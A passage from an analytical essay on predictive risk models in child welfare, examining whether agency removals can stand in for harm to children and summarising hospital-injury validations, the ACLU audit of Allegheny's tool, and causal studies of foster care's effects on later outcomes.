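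Under the second proposal, software might have advised Tess's teacher to call a food program and a clothing bank, and Tess might have got a meal and a coat without a referral. The same advice could delay help for a child whose hunger is a sign of something worse, so the tool's builders still have to decide which danger it should detect.

Other proposals needed little or no technology. Participants wanted smaller caseloads, better pay and training, and decisions by teams instead of individuals. One suggested repealing laws such as the Adoption and Safe Families Act. Several wanted to give families the money that agencies spend on models. Allegheny spent more than $1 million on the developers alone. A workshop can't test whether any of these proposals would work better than a model. Some participants doubted one alternative, checklists like Structured Decision Making, because they said caseworkers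 already manipulate them to get the answer they want.

Parents did not always favor abolition more than workers did. Four child protection workers in one session all agreed that abolishing the system would be best, while several parents who were very critical of it wanted to shrink and reform it instead. One parent wanted to reform the agencies but abolish the models, while two of the workers wanted to abolish the agencies but still find a use for the tools. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all, but some of the people they interviewed wanted models to decide who gets help first.

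### Whether a well-being target would widen surveillance

A model with a safety target at least predicts events that can give an agency legal grounds to act. Well-being covers friendships, grades, moods and health, and most children have trouble with one of these at some point. In Allegheny's data, 9 percent of children entered foster care within two years. If a county trained a model to find the quarter of children with the lowest well-being scores, almost three times as many would count as positive cases. An agency that acted on the model's predictions would have a reason to visit many families whom nobody suspects of maltreatment.

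The model would also need more data. Font and Gershoff suggest linking child welfare files to health, school and juvenile justice records, which show when a child is sick or suspended from school and what medication she takes. They propose this for decisions about placements and services, where it could do a lot of good. But if hotline staff had access to the same records, they could see a suspension or a prescription before anyone had accused the parents of anything.

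Workshop participants said that contact with services already leads to reports and investigations. A caseworker said that people who have more contact with systems "are the ones who get reported on constantly." One mother had called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. Another parent said that communities hide their struggles instead of asking for support. If an agency tries to measure children's well-being and parents expect it to see what they tell a therapist, some parents will stop going, and their children's well-being may get worse.

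Supporters of a well-being target can reply that a score need not lead to an investigation. Some of the workshop participants who opposed using models for investigations liked the idea of using them to decide who should get help first with housing, child care or medical bills. New York's housing model already works roughly this way. For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) interviewed Black parents whom the city's agency had scored, and several said being flagged had raised their priority for public housing. This is a large benefit for a family close to homelessness, and a model that predicted only maltreatment might have missed some of the families who needed it.

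Other parents in Washington's study described coercion during investigations, and said that in cases of domestic violence the agency's involvement had increased their danger. When the body that offers help can also remove children, a parent has to think about more than the help. Suppose a mother values home visits at b and the loss of her child at L. She believes that her chance of losing the child is p if she accepts the visits and q if she refuses. She will accept if

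b > (p − q) × L

Suppose a mother thinks losing her child would be 10,000 times as bad as the visits are good. If she thinks letting a visitor in raises the risk of losing her child by just one in a thousand, she will turn down help she wants. If she thinks refusing would look suspicious and so carry the greater risk, she may accept visits she doesn't want. If she thinks the risk is the same either way, her choice depends only on whether the visits are useful.

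An agency could try to make them equal by having a separate organization offer the help and by keeping the scores and parents' answers out of its own files. Some participants asked for strict rules against repurposing data, and Stapleton and colleagues suggest laws that require elected officials to approve such tools. Wald's separate, voluntary system of family support would go further. But home visitors and therapists outside the agency usually still have to report suspected maltreatment. Some participants therefore wanted to end anonymous reports, or mandated reporting altogether. That would make help safer to accept, but it would also leave some abused children unnoticed.

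Another reply is to use the scores to evaluate the agency. The Annie E. Casey Foundation (2020), which funds work on child welfare, says that data tools should help communities hold systems accountable. One workshop participant, who runs a private child welfare agency and was once in foster care, said of the data, "It's measuring the system." She said that a family with six past cases had shown six times that the agency wasn't helpful.

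The arithmetic for this is simple. A model gives each family a probability, and the sum of the probabilities is the number of bad outcomes to expect:

Ratio = actual bad outcomes ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

If a provider serves 200 families with an average predicted risk of 15 percent, the model predicts that 30 will have a bad outcome. If 42 do, the ratio of actual to predicted bad outcomes is 1.4, and someone should ask the provider why. But the predictions are based on past outcomes in the same system, so if agencies everywhere treat families badly, a bad agency will have a ratio of about 1. This weakness matters a great deal to Roberts's side.

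An agency judged on substantiated maltreatment can improve its ratio by removing children who didn't need to leave home, because they are no longer with the parents who might have maltreated them. If the agency is judged instead on how the children are doing a year later, the damage from a needless removal can count against it. Abolitionists want evidence of the harm that agencies do, and a well-being measure fits that demand better than a safety measure does. It also needn't involve scoring individual families. An outside body could survey a random sample of children and parents and publish only averages, so that no caseworker would see a family's answers.

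The surveillance worry is weaker for children who are already in foster care, since the state is responsible for them and has to choose where they live. Using a model to pick a foster home based on a child's interests and school records doesn't put a new family under surveillance. It could still hurt the parents if a caseworker used the model's scores to compare the foster home with theirs. A caseworker in one workshop said that a mother on welfare with one or a few children received $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in her county got at least $1,000. A child might well score higher in the foster home partly because the foster parents received more money.

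## Whether agency decisions can stand in for harm to children

Defenders of current risk models accept a child's removal from home as a measure of harm because removals leave dated records. Critics object that these records show only what an agency did. How closely removals follow harm is partly a factual question, which researchers in Allegheny County have tried to answer with hospital and death records.

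Let H mean that a child suffers maltreatment and R that the agency removes the child from home. Every removed child either suffered maltreatment or did not, so

P(R) = P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | not H) × P(not H)

People want to know the chance of harm to a child, but a model trained on removals estimates the chance that the agency will remove the child. That depends on the chance of harm, the share of harmed children whom the agency removes, and the share of unharmed children whom it removes. The model's predictions therefore reflect the agency's habits as well as harm to children.

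This would do little damage if the agency had the same habits with every child. Call the two shares a and b, and write h for P(H). Then

P(R) = b + (a − b) × h

As long as a is larger than b, children in more danger get higher scores. The probabilities would be wrong as estimates of harm but would still rank the children correctly, and a score from 1 to 20 is only a ranking. The ranking goes wrong when a or b differs between children whom the predictors can distinguish.

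The figures in this example are invented:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children who suffer harm | 5% | 5% |
| Harmed children whom the agency removes | 60% | 40% |
| Unharmed children whom the agency removes | 5% | 2% |
| Removal rate | 7.75% | 3.9% |
| Share of removed children who had suffered harm | 39% | 51% |

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 10,000 children, 500 of whom are harmed. The agency removes 300 of the harmed children and 475 of the unharmed children in Group 1, compared with 200 and 190 in Group 2. A well-fitted model that predicts removal gives children in Group 1 about twice the average risk score of children in Group 2, even though harm is equally common in both groups. A child in Group 2 would need a 15 percent chance of harm, three times the average, to match the average prediction for Group 1.

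The developer sees only the removal rates, 7.75 and 3.9 percent. The same rates would appear if harm were three times as common in Group 1 (about 10 percent against 3) and the agency treated both groups alike, removing 60 percent of harmed children and 2 percent of unharmed ones. Font and Gershoff's view that racial gaps in foster care generally mirror gaps in maltreatment is a version of this explanation. Roberts would blame the agency's habits. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from removal records alone, however many there are.

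A model's accuracy can't show whether agency decisions can stand in for harm to children. Developers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported 0.76 for the second version of Allegheny's tool (0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others). But if prejudice affected which children caseworkers removed, a model that had learned that prejudice would predict removals better, and so have a higher AUC, as long as the prejudice persisted.

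### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Nobody investigated the teacher's call about Tess, so no file can show whether an investigation that winter would have ended in a removal. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision a tool is meant to inform also determines which outcomes the files contain.

For version 2 of Allegheny's tool, the developers had 82,211 records, each pairing a child with a referral. They trained and tested the model only on the 45,801 where the agency had investigated. But the tool also scores the kinds of calls that screeners used to dismiss. Suppose two families had identical records, and a screener chose only one for investigation because the caller sounded frightened. That family was probably in more trouble, so a model trained on its case will overstate the other family's risk. Version 2 reduces this problem by using the allegation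 itself as a predictor, which version 1 did not.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem, which is that investigations change later outcomes. Its model, trained on calls that nobody investigated, estimates the chance that someone will refer a child again within six months if the agency does nothing. Testing the model against every child's actual outcome would make it seem wrong about the families whom an investigation had helped. Testing it only on uninvestigated calls would underrepresent families with a history of abuse, because screeners investigate those families more often.

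They therefore used a method called doubly robust estimation, which combines two models. One gives π(X), the chance that screeners investigate a child with features X. The other gives μ(X), the chance of a new referral if they don't. Let T be 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not, and let Y be 1 if someone referred the child again. In the standard form of the method, each child then counts as

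μ(X) + (1 − T) × (Y − μ(X)) ÷ (1 − π(X))

For an investigated child, this is the prediction μ(X). For a child the agency did not investigate, it adds the prediction error, scaled up so that the child also represents similar children who were investigated.

Suppose screeners investigated 75 of 100 similar children, each child's predicted chance of a new referral, μ(X), is 30 percent, and 10 of the 25 children not investigated had a new referral. The predictions for all 100 add up to 30. For the 25, the differences between actual and predicted referrals add up to 10 × 0.7 − 15 × 0.3 = 2.5, and dividing by the 25 percent chance of not being investigated gives 10. Adding this to 30 gives an estimate of 40 new referrals per 100 children, which matches the observed 10 out of 25 and corrects a prediction that was too low. The method works if either the model of new referrals or the model of the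 chance of not being investigated is right.

Coston and colleagues also showed that adjusting a score to make it fairer by the usual measures can make it less fair by measures that account for the effects of investigations.

The method still assumes that the records capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which nobody can test. It also doesn't change the outcome being predicted, so even a perfect estimate of new referrals is an estimate of phone calls rather than harm. When the outcome is removal, it makes little sense to ask what would happen without an investigation, because a court won't remove a child over a call that nobody looked into. Allegheny's model instead estimates the chance of removal if the agency does investigate.

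Another approach is to estimate what a child's risk would be if the child had been of a different race. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that this would be inappropriate in child welfare, because staff have to act whenever a child is in danger, even if the danger comes partly from the effects of racism.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers both the use of a wrong label and the effect of the decision on outcomes. A decision can change both the outcome a decision-maker cares about (Y*) and the recorded proxy for it (Y), and not always in the same direction. In the paper's medical example, enrolling a patient in a treatment program improves the patient's health but raises the cost of care, which is the proxy. Similarly, an investigation could make a child's removal more likely and an injury less likely.

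Using an agency decision, such as removing a child from home, as a proxy for harm raises two separate questions: how well the predictors forecast the decision, and how well the decision measures harm. An AUC for removals measures only the first. To answer the second, researchers have to compare removals, or the scores based on them, with evidence of harm from outside the agency.

### Hospital injuries

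The developers of Allegheny's tool accepted that this was needed and compared its scores with records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh.

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, August 2020) reports the best-known results. It covers 47,305 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016. Their average age was eight, and about 60 percent were Black. The paper compares emergency visits and hospital stays from 2002 to 2015 for the 5 percent of children with the highest scores and the half with the lowest.

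| Reason for the hospital visit | Highest 5%, per 100 children | Lowest half, per 100 children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

(One online copy of the abstract gives these rates per 1,000 children. The confidence intervals fit only rates per 100, given the size of the groups.)

The researchers also looked at cancer as a placebo test. Abuse doesn't cause childhood cancer, so if high-scoring children had more of it, the score might just reflect how often children are in hospital. They found no association between the score and cancer.

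Vaithianathan told AUT, the New Zealand university where she works, that the study settled "a longstanding debate about child removal as a 'proxy' for future harm". The study does rule out the view that the score reflects only the agency's habits, since those habits alone would not put children in hospital with injuries. The true link between scores and injuries may be even stronger than the table shows, because agencies remove many high-scoring children from their homes, which gives their parents less opportunity to injure them.

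But the rates don't show how many injured children had low scores. The top 5 percent contained about 2,400 children, and at 2.0 per 100, some 47 of them had a hospital visit for abuse. The lowest half contained about 23,700 children, and at 0.2 per 100, about 47 of them also had one. A score can be a good sign of danger and still miss many of the children who get hurt. The study did not test a model trained directly on injuries, which might do no better because abuse injuries serious enough for hospital are rare.

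The developers' 2019 report on version 2 includes a test closer to how the county uses the tool. It compares high-risk referrals, which staff investigate unless a supervisor overrides the default, with all others. A referral counted as high-risk if any child on it scored above 17 and at least one child on it was 16 or younger. Twenty-four percent of referrals met both conditions. The table shows odds ratios for hospital visits after the referral. For rare events like these, an odds ratio of 1.5 means the event was roughly 1.5 times as common after high-risk referrals as after other referrals.

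| Reason for the hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These ratios are much smaller than nine or ten to one, mainly because the high-risk group is larger and the comparison group includes children with middling scores. At the threshold where the county changes its default, the score separates injured children from others only modestly. The score is no more closely related to abuse injuries than to injuries in general.

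The cancer result casts some doubt on the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only". Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the ratio for abuse injuries in the same group. This could be chance, since cancer is rare and the table contains a dozen results. It could also mean that the score partly reflects poor health or frequent hospital use among these children.

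All three injury ratios are lower for Black children. The NZ Herald reported that in the 2020 study, high-scoring white children were 13 times as likely as low-scoring white children to have a hospital visit for abuse, and 15 times as likely to have one for self-harm or suicide. Vaithianathan concluded that agencies may be "under protecting" white children.

The same ratios could have other explanations. If caseworkers removed Black children on weaker evidence, removal would be a less reliable sign of harm for them, which could weaken the association between score and injury. The association would also be weaker if Black children with low scores were injured more often than white children with low scores, in which case the tool would be underestimating the danger to Black children. A ratio within each group can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show how often children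 of different races with the same score are injured.

Hospital records also contain judgments. According to HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* (2024), Salimi-Jazi and colleagues at Stanford found that, among children admitted to hospital after traumatic injuries, doctors suspected abuse more often when the child was Black, even after adjustment for other factors. A doctor who records an injury as abuse may therefore share some of the caseworkers' bias. Counting all injuries avoids most of this problem, and in Allegheny the racial difference appears in that count too.

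Predicting a medical diagnosis is also difficult. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model built to identify children with a diagnosis of abuse or neglect from their insurance claims. Its AUC was only 0.62. The reported sensitivity of 98.5 percent and specificity of 9.5 percent are inconsistent with the reported accuracy of 75 percent. Because 26.5 percent of the sample had a diagnosis, the accuracy would be about 33 percent. Swapping sensitivity and specificity gives 75 percent. If the two figures were swapped by mistake, the model found fewer than one in ten of the diagnosed children.

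### Newborns and the Hello Baby model

Allegheny County also uses removal as a proxy for harm in a second tool, which scores babies whom nobody has reported. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) reports that over half of the county's cases in which a child died or nearly died from abuse or neglect had no earlier referral, so a tool that scores hotline calls could not have helped those children. The county started Hello Baby in September 2020 to offer help earlier, which families can refuse. Every family can use the program's website and support line. An outreach worker contacts families with moderate needs, and those with the most complex needs are offered a social worker and a family engagement specialist.

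One of two Allegheny tools is a model that helps decide which families to contact with an offer of help. About six weeks after a birth, it estimates the chance that the agency will remove the baby by age three. Mothers learn about it at the hospital and can opt out by postcard. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the two tools to show why a model's prediction and the task it supports need to be examined separately. The tools predict similar outcomes, but a high score from the other one can lead to an investigation instead of an offer of help.

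Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, built a model from 52,520 births between 2012 and 2015. They trained it on 39,365 births and tested it on the other 13,155, keeping siblings together so that no family was in both sets. It predicted removals very well, with an AUC of 0.93. Of the babies with the top 5 percent of risk scores, 19.9 percent were later removed, and this group accounted for 54 percent of all removals.

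The researchers then compared the top 5 percent with everyone else over the first three years, using outcomes that the model had not been trained to predict.

| Outcome | Times as likely in the top 5% |
| --- | --- |
| Mother spent a night in the county jail | 30.5 |
| Mother died | 27.4 |
| Mother qualified for homelessness services | 14.8 |
| Agency opened a case | 13.6 |
| Child died or nearly died through violence, accident or maltreatment | 5.5 |
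| Child died of any cause | 3.5 |

The fifth row matters most for judging the proxy, and it is good evidence that the model finds babies in real danger. The model also did better than simpler rules. If the county had picked random families on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or mothers aged 19 or younger, the figure would have been between 2.8 and 3.3. The researchers call deaths and near-deaths the best "ground truth" in administrative records, although these include some accidents that may have involved no maltreatment.

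Jail and homelessness are weaker checks because the developers also searched earlier criminal justice and homelessness records for predictors. A case opening is weaker still because it usually comes before a removal.

The model was much better at predicting removals than the worst harm. About 93 of the 52,520 children died or nearly died in the ways counted in the fifth row. A relative risk of 5.5 implies that about 21 of them were in the top 5 percent. This priority group contained 54 percent of the removals in the test data but only about 23 percent of these deaths and near-deaths. Some of that gap is unavoidable because accidents are hard to predict, and the 23 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on so few cases. Still, a county that knew only the first percentage would think that its program reached most of the babies in danger.

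The developers left children who died during the three years out of the training data, because a child who has died can't be removed from home. Labeling them zero would have been worse, since the model would have learned to treat them as safe. But leaving them out means that a model meant to prevent severe maltreatment was trained without the children who died from it. The developers argue that deaths are too rare to train on and more useful as a check afterwards, and with 93 cases they are probably right.

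Research from New Zealand found a similar result with a different proxy, substantiated maltreatment. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein trained a model to predict this proxy among children born in 2010, then scored those born in 2011. The model could identify at birth the children most likely to be hospitalized or die by age three, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018).

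The people who built the models carried out all these studies, using old records. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose ongoing funding for their work with Allegheny County. A forward-looking study would be stronger but is hard to justify. In 2015 it emerged that officials had sought ethical approval to score 60,000 New Zealand newborns and see whether those with high scores went on to suffer abuse. The minister responsible, Anne Tolley, wrote "these are children not lab rats" on the proposal and stopped the study.

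### What else can raise a score

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and elsewhere, criticizes the hotline tool in detail. The county gave them its referral data from 2010 to 2014 and the weights for several versions of the model. They mainly studied the version in use in 2021 and retrained it without certain predictors to see what changed.

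They found pairs of records that were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioral health services. The child's score was up to three points higher when the adult had used them. A history of using these services could raise the score because the parent's illness endangers the child, which increases h in the equation, or because caseworkers and judges are quicker to remove a child from a parent with a psychiatric history, which increases a or b.

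In defending its use of disability data, the county told Associated Press reporters Ho and Burke that the data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. In another Associated Press story, carried by Fortune (2023), the county said the outcome was a child's removal from home after a maltreatment report. Disability data could predict removal because these parents are more dangerous or because the agency is more suspicious of them, and the county's defense doesn't rule out the second possibility.

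Juvenile probation records raise the same issue. Of the households with a Black member, 27 percent included someone who had been on juvenile probation, compared with 9 percent of other households. Removing the juvenile probation predictors lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737 and cut the share of affected families labeled high-risk by more than 10 percent. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that keeping these predictors is a policy choice. This seems right, especially when the AUC is measured against removals, because a gain of 0.002 in predicting an agency's decisions is a poor reason to count a teenager's old probation record against a family.

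Their other main objection is that one child's high score decides the result for the whole household, which would be a problem even if removal were a perfect proxy. In their example, a caller reports a concern about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the tool labels the referral high-risk because a fifteen-year-old in the household scores 18. Individual scores were distributed similarly by race except at the very top and bottom, but the tool labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of others.

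The audit did not measure harm, so the gap between 33 and 20 percent doesn't by itself show that the tool is biased. Black households might face more danger, or the agency might remove their children more readily. The county has the burden of showing which explanation is right, because it acts on the scores.

Gerchick and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. The tool influences which families the agency investigates, investigations lead to removals, and developers then treat removals as the truth when they test or retrain the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services partly addresses this by never showing investigators and caseworkers the score, so it can't directly affect their decision to remove a child. A model trained only on investigated referrals also doesn't automatically give a group higher scores just because the agency investigated more of its families. The loop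 can still operate through the predictors, because an investigation leaves a record, and past contact with the agency can raise a family's score the next time someone calls.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when the paper came out. In its 2024 summary of research, the county responds to critics mainly by citing studies of how racial gaps changed after the tool was introduced. Those studies examine the tool's effects and don't address whether the outcome it predicts represents harm to children.

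### Danger, neglect and the rest of a child's life

For a child in the top 5 percent, the harm that the county's public page describes is very different from the removal that the model predicts. Earlier research cited by the ACLU found that fewer than half of children with the highest score are removed. In the hospital study, 14.5 percent of the top group had a visit for an injury and 2 percent had one for abuse. These figures cover different periods, but by any of them a screener would be badly wrong to think that a score of 20 meant harm was nearly certain. The public page would be more accurate if it said that the score ranks children by their chance of removal, and that children with high scores also go to hospital with injuries more often.

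The hospital results support using removal as a marker of physical danger. They provide much less evidence about neglect, the most common recorded reason for placing a child in foster care. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, so staff use the score only when deciding about the remaining calls. Many of those are about things like missed meals, dirty homes and children left alone. The developers have therefore tested the score mostly against physical harm, which is not what these callers are reporting.

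Injury data capture some neglect, since an unsupervised toddler may fall down the stairs or drink bleach, but much neglect never brings a child to the emergency room. A girl can go hungry for a year, miss school to look after a baby brother and have untreated tooth decay without appearing in any of the hospital categories. If high scores identified children like her no better than chance, the tests so far would not have shown it.

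Hospital visits are an even weaker measure of how children feel or develop. Visits for self-harm come closest to measuring well-being, and the high rate in the top group suggests that some of these children are in serious distress. But a child who never goes to hospital for self-harm may not be doing well. Tess never went to hospital with an injury, so a test like Allegheny's would count her among the children who came to no harm.

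## Whether removal and permanent placement improve children's later lives

Tess is miserable at ten, but that doesn't show that the agency should have left her with her mother. At home she might have been happier, or she might have been in the next room during another overdose. Judging a removal means comparing the child's life after it with the life she would have had without it, and agency records contain only the first.

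Whether removal and permanent placement improve children's later lives affects which outcome a model should predict. If children whom an agency protects and settles in lasting homes nearly always do well later, it matters little if a developer predicts safety or permanency and leaves out well-being. But if many of them don't, a model can perform well on the outcome it was built to predict while the children it scores do badly.

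### Children who were already in trouble

*Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) reports that nearly 20 percent of American prison inmates under 30, and 28 percent of homeless people, had spent time in foster care. But agencies remove children who are already in trouble, and many of them would have struggled wherever they grew up. Because of this selection bias, the figures alone can't show whether foster care caused their later problems.

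In 2009, Berger, Bruch and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap comes from selection in *Estimating the "Impact" of Out-of-Home Placement on Child Well-Being*. They studied 2,453 children aged 4 to 17 from a national survey of families under investigation. All were living at home at the first interview, and 342 entered care before the second, which took place about two and a half years later on average. The children took tests of vocabulary and reasoning, and their current caregivers filled in a checklist of behavior problems.

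At the first interview, the children who later entered foster care averaged 21.0 on a scale of aggressive and delinquent behavior, where a higher score means more problems. The other children averaged 14.7. At the second interview, the averages were 17.7 and 13.1. The gap had shrunk from 6.3 points to 4.6, but someone who saw only the second interview would think that foster care had added those 4.6 points.

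Berger and colleagues then estimated the effect of placement using five methods that correct for selection in different ways. They applied each method to the full sample and to 308 matched pairs. To make the pairs, they estimated each child's chance of entering care with a probit regression, the same type of model as Allegheny's first, and matched each child who entered care with one who stayed home and had nearly the same chance. The table gives the estimated effects on aggressive and delinquent behavior, and an asterisk marks an estimate that chance is unlikely to explain.

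| Method | What it compares | All children | Matched pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | Final scores, adjusted for family background and type of maltreatment | +3.78* | +1.19 |
| Residualized change | Final scores, adjusted for the first score as well | +0.90 | +1.22 |
| Simple change | Each child's change in score, adjusted for background | −1.61* | +1.28 |
| Difference-in-differences | Average change in one group against average change in the other | −1.51 | +1.54 |
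| Fixed effects | Each child's later score against the same child's earlier one | −1.45* | +1.59 |

In the full sample, foster care seems to make behavior worse or better depending on the method used. In the matched pairs, none of the estimates for behavior, anxiety and withdrawal, or the two tests is statistically significant. Berger and colleagues conclude that placement has little average effect on behavior or cognitive skills, at least in the short term.

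"Little effect" is a slightly generous reading of the last column. All five estimates point toward worse behavior, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the bottom estimate runs from about −0.5 to 3.7 points. The upper end is a third of a standard deviation, so the results for the pairs are consistent with either no effect or moderate harm. Comparing the checklists is also a problem because different people filled in the first and second ones for 84 percent of the children who entered care, often a mother and then a foster mother, who may notice different things. The sample left out 694 children who had no interview at home and probably came from the most dangerous families.

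Comparing children with their own past can also mislead, because agencies tend to act when a family is at its worst, and some families recover anyway. In *Before and after out-of-home placement*, Cavalca, Ejrnæs and Gørtz (2022) found that children's mental health and criminal behavior got worse in the run-up to placement. Afterwards hospital stays fell and schooling improved, but a comparison group of children whom caseworkers had rated as at risk of placement also improved.

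### Strict and lenient investigators

All of these methods can correct only for differences that someone recorded or that stay constant. If a father starts drinking heavily after the first interview, his drinking may lead both to his son's removal and to the son's fights at school, and researchers using these methods will wrongly attribute the fights to foster care.

Doyle got around this problem by using the way Illinois assigns investigators. A new case generally goes to the next person on a rotating list, so it is close to chance whether a family gets a strict investigator, who often has children removed, or a lenient one. The children who get strict investigators should therefore be like the others in every respect, recorded or not. Doyle checked the recorded characteristics and found that a child's age, race and sex, the allegation and who reported it did not predict how strict the investigator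 was. He left out sexual abuse cases because they go to specialists.

The effect of removal is then a ratio:

Effect = (average outcome with strict investigators − average outcome with lenient ones) ÷ (removal rate with strict investigators − removal rate with lenient ones)

In *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle, 2008), 14 percent of children entered care when their investigator was at the lenient end of the range (the 10th percentile), compared with 21 percent when the investigator was at the strict end (the 90th). Police later arrested 25 percent of the first group as adults and 28 percent of the second. If the investigators differed in nothing else that matters, removing seven more children per hundred led to three more being arrested as adults, or about 43 per hundred removals. Doyle's full calculation, which uses the whole range of investigators, gives 39.

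The division turns an error of one percentage point in the arrest rates into an error of 14 points in the estimate, so even studies of tens of thousands of children have wide margins of error.

The design also assumes that investigators affect children's futures only through removal, and that a strict investigator would remove every child whom a lenient one would, plus some others. The first assumption would fail if, for example, strict investigators also sent more families to drug treatment.

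The comparison measures the effect of removal only on marginal children, about whom investigators might disagree. Every investigator would remove a baby with several unexplained fractures, and none would remove a girl over one missed dental appointment. Children like these appear equally often on both sides of the comparison, so their outcomes cancel out.

### Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island

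Other economists have since used the design elsewhere. Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, applied it to schoolchildren in Michigan. Bald, Chyn and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, used it to study young children in Rhode Island. The table compares their results with Doyle's.

| Place and date of investigation | Children | Estimated effect of removal on marginal children |
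| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, 1990–2001 | 15,039 to 30,415, depending on the outcome, mostly aged 5 to 15 and all on Medicaid | Juvenile court appearance up 35 points, teenage birth up 29 points, earnings down $1,296 a quarter |
| Illinois outside Cook County, 1990–2003 | 23,254, aged 4 to 16 | Adult arrest up 39 points, conviction up 40, prison up 22 |
| Michigan, 2008–2016 | 186,250 pupils in 242,233 investigations | New maltreatment report down 13 points, school attendance up 5.5 points, math scores up 0.36 standard deviations |
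| Rhode Island, 2000–2015 | 5,756 with school records, all under 6 when first investigated | Girls: test scores up 1.37 standard deviations, repeating a grade down 43 points. Boys: no detectable effect |

The estimated effects in Illinois are very large. About 17 percent of the children in the juvenile court sample went to juvenile court, so an increase of 35 percentage points means that removal roughly tripled the rate among marginal children. The estimated loss of earnings exceeds the sample's average earnings of $1,044 a quarter. The estimate for teenage births could be due to chance. Doyle advised caution about the sizes of the effects, and a second statistical method put the effect on adult arrests at 22 points instead of 39. His more modest conclusion, that removal was unlikely to have benefited these children much, is easier to accept.

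Removal in Illinois improved children's health care. Foster children there are supposed to see a doctor within 90 days, and removal raised the chance of a checkup within a year by about 41 percentage points. A federal reviewer reading the case files would have counted those checkups toward a well-being outcome, even though removal apparently also led to more teenagers going to court.

In Michigan, by contrast, removed children did better on nearly every measure. About 25 percent of marginal children who stayed home were the subject of a new maltreatment report each year, and removal halved that share. Removed children attended about ten more days of school a year. Their math scores also rose, although that result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Juvenile crime seemed to fall, but the estimate is imprecise. The same two economists, Baron and Gross (2022), later followed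 Michigan children into adulthood and report in *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* that placement substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions.

Children removed from home in Michigan spent an average of 19 months in care, and in the first year they did no better than similar children who stayed at home. The gains came later, when most of the removed children were back with their parents. Gross and Baron think this happened because the parents had changed. After a removal, parents got drug treatment, counseling or parenting classes, and a court had to agree that the home was safe before the child returned. Adults whose first victim entered foster care were also less likely to maltreat a child years later.

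These children lost the care of their psychological parent for a year and a half and later did better, which seems to count against the theory that children need unbroken care from one such parent. But this is only a partial test of the theory, because the children were of school age and most of them got the same parent back.

The estimated effect on girls in Rhode Island, a gain of 1.37 standard deviations, is too large to take literally, because it would lift a girl from the middle of her class to about the 91st percentile. For boys, the estimates are so imprecise that Bald and colleagues could not rule out large benefits or large harm. They found no significant effects on children who were six or older at the first investigation.

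Gross and Baron criticized an earlier version of the Rhode Island study for covering only substantiated cases. The investigator who decides on removal also decides whether to substantiate, so a strict investigator's substantiated cases may differ from a lenient one's even if both started with the same mix. When Gross and Baron limited their own Michigan data to substantiated cases, the estimated benefits became much smaller. Bald and colleagues replied by checking the unsubstantiated records they could get, and found that investigators who dismissed more allegations did not differ significantly in how often they removed children. That answers part of the objection, but the check covers only some of the years because Rhode Island deletes unsubstantiated records after a time.

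### Why the answers differ

The difference between the Illinois and Michigan results is too large to be chance. Gross and Baron used earlier research to convert the loss of earnings Doyle found into an equivalent fall in math scores, which was about 0.83 standard deviations. Their own results rule out a fall that large, as well as a tripling of juvenile crime.

Gross and Baron think that children's experience in care is the most likely explanation. In Illinois in the 1990s, the typical stay was over two years longer than in Michigan, and 45 percent of foster children had lived in three or more homes, compared with 31 percent in Michigan. The 1997 law that set deadlines for permanency came midway through the period Doyle studied, so care may also have improved everywhere. Gross and Baron also mention that more children are now placed with relatives, but this doesn't fit the comparison well,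 because half of the first placements in Illinois were already with relatives, while 35 percent of Michigan's foster children lived with relatives in 2015.

The effects of removal may also depend on the child's age. The harm Doyle found in court and teenage birth outcomes was mainly among children aged ten and over, and the overall benefit in Michigan was large only for those aged ten and under. But in Illinois, removal before ten was associated with a larger loss of employment than later removal, and the effects on adult arrest were similar for both age groups.

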